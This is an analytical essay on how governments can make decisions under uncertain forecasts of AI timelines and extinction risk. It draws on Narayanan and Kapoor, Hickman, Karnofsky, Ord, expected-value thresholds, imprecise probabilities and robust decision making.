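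Testers can sometimes detect a forecaster who systematically overstates rare risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can. In their example, forecasters F and G predict different events, so luck affects each of them separately. If both predicted the same events, most of the effect of luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a chance below 1%, so a tester who asked only about rare events would need about 1,000 questions. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the 1% forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that.

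However, nobody can write even 300 test questions that resemble AI extinction. The argument against relying on track records therefore still holds, but it depends on the lack of similar cases and doesn't need the hundred million figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published risk estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to study AI and partly because scoring rules can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Her median is 0.1%, but she will get the best expected score by reporting the average, 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people mean by her true belief. But she should still use 3.4% when deciding what to do, because a one in three chance that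 the risk is 10% alone makes disaster about 3.3% likely.

### What stated probabilities are good for

Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked at Metaculus, replied to the essay within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She first argued that people who reject numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

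Hickman also thinks numbers can show where a disagreement comes from. She imagines one person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts power across the United States for a day. The first gives this a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise his only to 10.2%, because he already expects such attacks.

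The first person's estimates are inconsistent. She gives the attack a 1% chance and extinction after it a one in a thousand chance, which together make a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times her estimate for extinction by any route. Hickman doesn't mention this mistake, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would worry her more.

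People can also follow a number as it changes. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. By 28 January they gave it 45%, and on 11 February the figure rose to 70% overnight. Russia invaded on 24 February, two weeks after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks confident prose is safer than an uncertain number. It doesn't answer the objection about extinction, because one success proves little and wars have many precedents.

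Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. Hickman asks which range they mean. One of their readers objected that the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. That claim is itself a forecast, and they give it no more support from similar cases, theory or track record than they find in the forecasts they reject. If nobody can justify putting the risk at 10%, nobody can justify calling it negligible either, which is much what Scott Alexander told Tyler Cowen.

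Their answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a sensible rule for deciding who has to make the argument, but it doesn't lower the risk. A government that follows it is still choosing to accept the risk, however large or small it is.

### From extinction to timelines

Some of these objections do not apply to timeline forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable and more meaningful than forecasting extinction, and that a good record on milestones is some evidence of future accuracy. Forecasters can extend measured trends and check intermediate results every year.

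On most estimates, AGI within the next few decades isn't a rare event. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 30 unrelated milestones a 20% chance and another gives each 50%. The first expects six to happen and the second expects 15. If one of the two is right, a tester who sides with the first when ten or fewer happen, and with the second otherwise, will pick the right one at least 95% of the time.

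Definitions remain a problem. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams. They thought passing those exams was such weak evidence of ability to do real work that the forecast was nearly useless for policy. The tournament results also suggest that skill at forecasting milestones may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

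Officials also need to know more than the date. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 might put the chance that it then causes a catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, which gives a combined risk of 0.05% to 10%. Halting AI research would be hard to justify from the date alone. A programme to retrain workers depends more directly on what AI can do and when, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that lower-stakes policies like this need less justification.

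### Karnofsky's reasons for not waiting

In 2021, Karnofsky argued against waiting for experts to agree on AI timelines, which officials might want to do even if they accept that the forecasts carry some information. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He expected many readers to find this too wild, notice how few people were discussing it, and want to wait until a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts had reached a consensus, as in climate science. He shared their worry that the discussion was small and insular, but still thought they should not wait.

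One argument for acting before experts agree on a date is that advanced AI might be developed before they do. By analogy, if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be foolish to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting them. The argument is persuasive as long as the early steps require little sacrifice compared with the harm from acting late.

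His second reason is Cunningham's law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Open Philanthropy had commissioned reports and reviews partly to find a fatal flaw in its own view. The best critics might still be ignoring the idea because they thought it silly, and they would be more likely to attack it if it became influential. Something like this has since happened, with detailed objections from Erdil, Naam and others. But people can commit money and careers to an influential idea before its critics respond, which makes the idea harder to give up.

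Karnofsky's third reason is that people who always insist on a robust consensus can never be among the first to act on an important problem. Someone who expects aliens to land next year could make the same argument, so it needs a limit. Karnofsky's limit is that people should first investigate as far as they reasonably can, then act if the only remaining objections are the lack of consensus and a general fear of fooling themselves.

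The cost of acting matters too. Suppose a funder hears 20 strange warnings that she can't refute, one of which is true, and early action on that one would save £100 million. If acting on each warning costs £1 million, she should act on all 20. If each costs £10 million, she would spend £200 million to save £100 million. His third reason therefore supports research and cheap preparations much better than it supports expensive ones.

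In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco checked Karnofsky's sources for mistakes. They found his forecast reasonable but said he should have explained how much weight he gave each source. Of the nine studies in his summary, they found only three with usable probabilities: the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra's model, and an estimate by Tom Davidson that used only basic facts such as how long people had been trying to build advanced AI. They then pooled the three in several ways.

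| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Cotra's model | 18% | over 50% | 80% |
| Davidson's estimate | 8% | 13% | about 20% |
| Pooled as separate measurements of one date | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Pooled by averaging probabilities | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

Both pooled rows give Cotra's model about 65% of the weight and the survey about 30%. One row treats the sources as separate measurements of the same thing, which should narrow the answer, while the other averages them, which keeps the full spread. The estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 is more than twice as high under one method as under the other, so a reader can't reconstruct Karnofsky's reasoning from his sources alone.

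Simon and Vasco also considered whether publishing such forecasts might do harm. If governments and companies believe powerful AI is close, they may rush to build it first and spend less on safety. Simon and Vasco doubted that Karnofsky's forecast would have this effect, because his median of 2060 was later than the Metaculus date at the time. The worry applies more to forecasters who now publish dates a few years away.

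### From disagreement to a wide range

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) offers a way to start planning before the experts agree. Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long and instead spread their probability over a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means AI that is doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were bad enough.

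His first reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think many equally capable people are almost certainly wrong. His second is that many of those people have wide ranges themselves. Even Kokotajlo's 80% interval for when AI will reach the top human level in nearly all mental work ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord suggests that simply mixing the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in their 2023 dialogue would be a decent start. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. To see what a mixture does, suppose each forecaster's 80% interval runs from their median divided by 3.6 to their median multiplied by 3.6. Cotra's interval would then be about 4 to 47 years.

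| How a listener weights them | Chance within 3 years | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 15% | 13 years | 2 to 76 years |
| 80% on the earliest, 10% on each of the others | 32% | 5 years | 1 to 30 years |
| 80% on the latest, 10% on each of the others | 5% | 31 years | 5 to 127 years |

The median depends heavily on whom the listener trusts, but the range is wide in every row. It would be fairly wide even if she trusted only the earliest forecaster, whose own interval runs from about 1 to 14 years. Ord's second reason therefore provides much of the support for a wide range. A listener can accept that range without accepting that the forecasters are equals, which is the most doubtful part of his first reason.

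Disagreement does not always justify a wide range. If the three experts had each studied separate evidence, a listener could treat their medians as three measurements of the same date, and the 80% interval would shrink to about 6 to 27 years. The narrower interval isn't justified here, because they had read much the same evidence and interpreted it differently. Disagreement that comes only from different definitions doesn't justify a wide range either.

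A wide range of forecasts can also have a gap in the middle. Suppose one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 because current methods are enough, and another is sure it will take until the 2050s because they aren't. Someone who trusts both equally should think AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2040. A smooth curve over the whole period would make 2040 look quite likely, although neither expert believes that. Ord's curve is smooth, which suits forecasters who are unsure, but planners should look at the individual forecasts before combining them.

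### Plans for early and late arrival

Officials who hear a wide range of dates may feel free to pick the one they like. Ord compares them to a mayor who carries on as normal after hearing that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, because the experts also think it might not. Officials may also wait for the uncertainty to clear up, but Ord expects it to last until the events are upon them, when only crude measures will still be possible.

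Planning only for the most likely period is also risky. Kokotajlo's forecast in March implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Under that forecast, a plan that worked only in the next term would have a 65% chance of failing.

Ord wants governments, academics and the public to prepare more for AI coming early. He suspects that specialists in AI risk already do plenty of this and neglect slower projects, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

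This calculation leaves out the possibility that help is worth more if AI comes early, when people are least prepared. Suppose a quick project does 10 units of good whenever AI arrives, and a slow one does 20 units but only if AI takes more than five years. With a one in five chance of early arrival, the slow project is worth 16 units on average and the quick one 10. But if each unit counts five times as much when AI comes early, the quick project is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 units, more than the slow one's 16. The two break even when early help counts four times as much. Ord agrees that work on AI safety is probably worth more now than it will be later, and he thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance of finishing too late.

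Plans for a late arrival must also account for how the world may change before then. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the same president and leading companies will probably still be in place. By 2035, some of those companies may have failed, China may make its own advanced chips, and voters may feel very strongly about AI. A plan that depends on the goodwill of one current chief executive is therefore mainly useful if transformative AI arrives early.

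### When disagreement makes no difference

Some decisions are the same whichever forecaster is right. Suppose a precaution costs £50 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion if AGI arrives before 2035. It costs one twentieth of the loss, so it is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%, and forecasters who disagree about the date can all support buying it if they each put the chance above that level.

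A forecaster who says 8% expects it to save £80 million, one who says 20% expects £200 million, and one who says 50% expects £500 million. All three should buy it, because each figure exceeds the £50 million cost. Only someone who says less than 5% should refuse; at 2%, the expected saving is £20 million. The first three don't need to settle their disagreement to make this decision.

If the precaution costs $C$, the loss is $L$, and the precaution would prevent a fraction $e$ of the loss, it is worth buying when

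$$p > \frac{C}{e \times L}$$

If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%, and the forecaster at 8% should now refuse. Disagreement about the date matters again, but only between people whose estimates fall on opposite sides of 10%. An official can therefore work out the threshold first and then ask experts whether their estimates are above or below it. This is close to Hickman's advice to start with how much risk the policymaker is willing to accept.

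The same test shows when disagreement about extinction risk matters. In the XPT, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% and the AI experts put it at 3%. A fully effective measure that cost a thousandth of the loss would pass on both estimates, and one that cost a twentieth would fail on both. A measure that cost a hundredth would pass only on the AI experts' estimate.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for precautions and urgent research even if there is only a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade. The formula supports this for any fully effective precaution that costs less than 1% of the loss. A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety* objects that AI risk already gets plenty of attention and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. If so, $e$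 is close to zero for any further spending, and even a high probability wouldn't justify spending more. The objection seems too strong for precautions such as hiring technical staff, but it rightly focuses on what the money would achieve.

The formula stops being useful if someone treats the loss as infinite, as some people do with extinction because it would also prevent all future lives. The threshold then falls to zero, so any precaution with the slightest chance of working passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is enough reason to believe in God. Precautions can also do harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development makes extinction more likely, $e$ is negative for such restrictions, and no probability of AGI would justify them on these grounds.

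An official should also ask what a forecast assumes. One commentator points out that extinction by asteroid is unlikely partly because people would try to divert the asteroid. Canceling the attempt because the risk is so low would be a mistake. Similarly, if a forecaster expects little harm from AGI because she assumes governments will take precautions, her low estimate is no reason to skip them.

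### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Sometimes one expert's range of probabilities includes values on both sides of the threshold. Cotra's best guess for transformative AI by 2036 was once 18%, but according to Simon and Vasco she thought anything from about 2% to 45% might be defensible. Some philosophers and statisticians would say she should just state the range. They think a person's belief can be an imprecise probability, which is a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't let her choose between.

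If the precaution is worth taking at every probability in the set, she should take it, and if it is worth taking at none of them, she shouldn't. With a threshold of 5%, a range of 2% to 45% includes probabilities on both sides, so she needs a further rule. A cautious rule is to pick the choice with the smallest worst expected loss across the range. If she skips the precaution, her worst expected loss is 45% of £1 billion, or £450 million. If she takes it, she loses £50 million at most, so under this rule she should take it.

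Adam Elga, who defended the equal-weight view of disagreement, also raised an objection to imprecise probabilities, which can be illustrated with two government programmes. One gains £15 million if AGI arrives before 2040 and loses £10 million otherwise. The other loses £10 million if AGI arrives before 2040 and gains £15 million otherwise. Suppose officials think the chance of AGI by 2040 is anywhere from 30% to 70%. The first programme has an expected loss of £2.5 million at 30%, and the second has the same expected loss at 70%. If officials follow the cautious rule and judge each programme by its worst expected result in that range, they reject both, although the two together would have gained £5 million whenever AGI arrived.

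A defender can reply that the officials should have judged the programmes as a pair. This works if both proposals arrive together, but a ministry may have to reject the first before anyone thinks of the second. Using a single probability avoids this problem. At 50%, for instance, each programme has an expected gain of £2.5 million, so the officials would accept both. A ministry that prefers ranges should at least consider its early and late plans together, as Ord recommends for work on AI in general.

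### Robust decision making

Officials can also test their plans before they assign probabilities. In robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts test several plans against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and then improve the plans. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most futures to one that does best under a single forecast.

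In an invented example, a ministry can wait, start a full programme now, or do some cheap groundwork now and start the rest when AI passes an agreed warning sign. The table gives the total loss in millions of pounds, including the cost of the plan.

| Plan | AGI before 2030 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI later or never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 700 |
| Full programme now | 300 | 300 | 250 | 250 |
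| Groundwork, then expand | 450 | 250 | 50 | 150 |

A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan for the same future. If AGI comes before 2030, waiting costs £700 million more than the full programme. The plan that begins with groundwork is best in only one of the three futures, but its regret is never more than £150 million.

The ministry can then ask how likely early arrival would have to be to change its choice. Groundwork costs £50 million more than waiting if AGI comes late, but saves £550 million if AGI comes before 2030. Even if AGI had no chance of arriving in the 2030s, groundwork would be the better choice as long as the chance of arrival before 2030 was above about 8%. Officials may be able to agree on whether the chance is that high even if they cannot agree on a date.

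The method's weakness is that analysts must choose which futures to include. The third plan depends on a warning sign. Suppose the analysts add a future in which AGI arrives before 2030 and the sign comes too late, so that groundwork loses £900 million, waiting £1,000 million and the full programme still £300 million. The largest regret for groundwork is now £600 million, and the full programme becomes the best choice. The result depends on whether this future belongs in the table, which depends on how likely it is. If the analysts leave it out, they are in effect giving it a probability of almost zero without having to defend that figure.

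Robust decision making is still useful because it shows officials which probability they need to argue about. In this case, they should ask experts how much warning there would be, a question they might have missed if they had started with the date.

### Four futures for 2030

Governments have a joint assessment of AI, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was one of the writers, and Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers, so the report had to accommodate very different views. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

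For AI progress up to 2030, it presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
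| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do month-long professional tasks | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or beats people at mental work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give no odds. They say planning for several scenarios is essential, but they recommend no particular policies. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also says in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, that the report makes no specific recommendations.

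Leaving out the odds makes a minister less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement, and it meant the experts didn't have to settle on a number that many of them would have rejected. But she may assume that four scenarios have a 25% chance each or, like Ord's mayor, plan for the most comfortable one. She also can't work out from the scenarios alone whether a precaution passes its threshold.

A report that gives no odds can also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, when AI could finish software tasks of about half an hour 80% of the time. They wrote that if the trend continued, AI could complete projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. METR recorded a task length of 3.1 hours in May 2026, three months after their report came out.

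Forecasters do give probabilities for one question, whether AI will soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. In a pilot study, the median superforecaster said 8% and the median specialist in AI forecasting said 20%. If AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, estimates rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%.

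A minister could use these numbers without deciding which group to believe. If a precaution against such a burst of progress cost a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it would be worth taking on either group's median estimate. If it cost a tenth, it would be worth taking only on the specialists' median, and she would then have reason to find out why the groups disagree.
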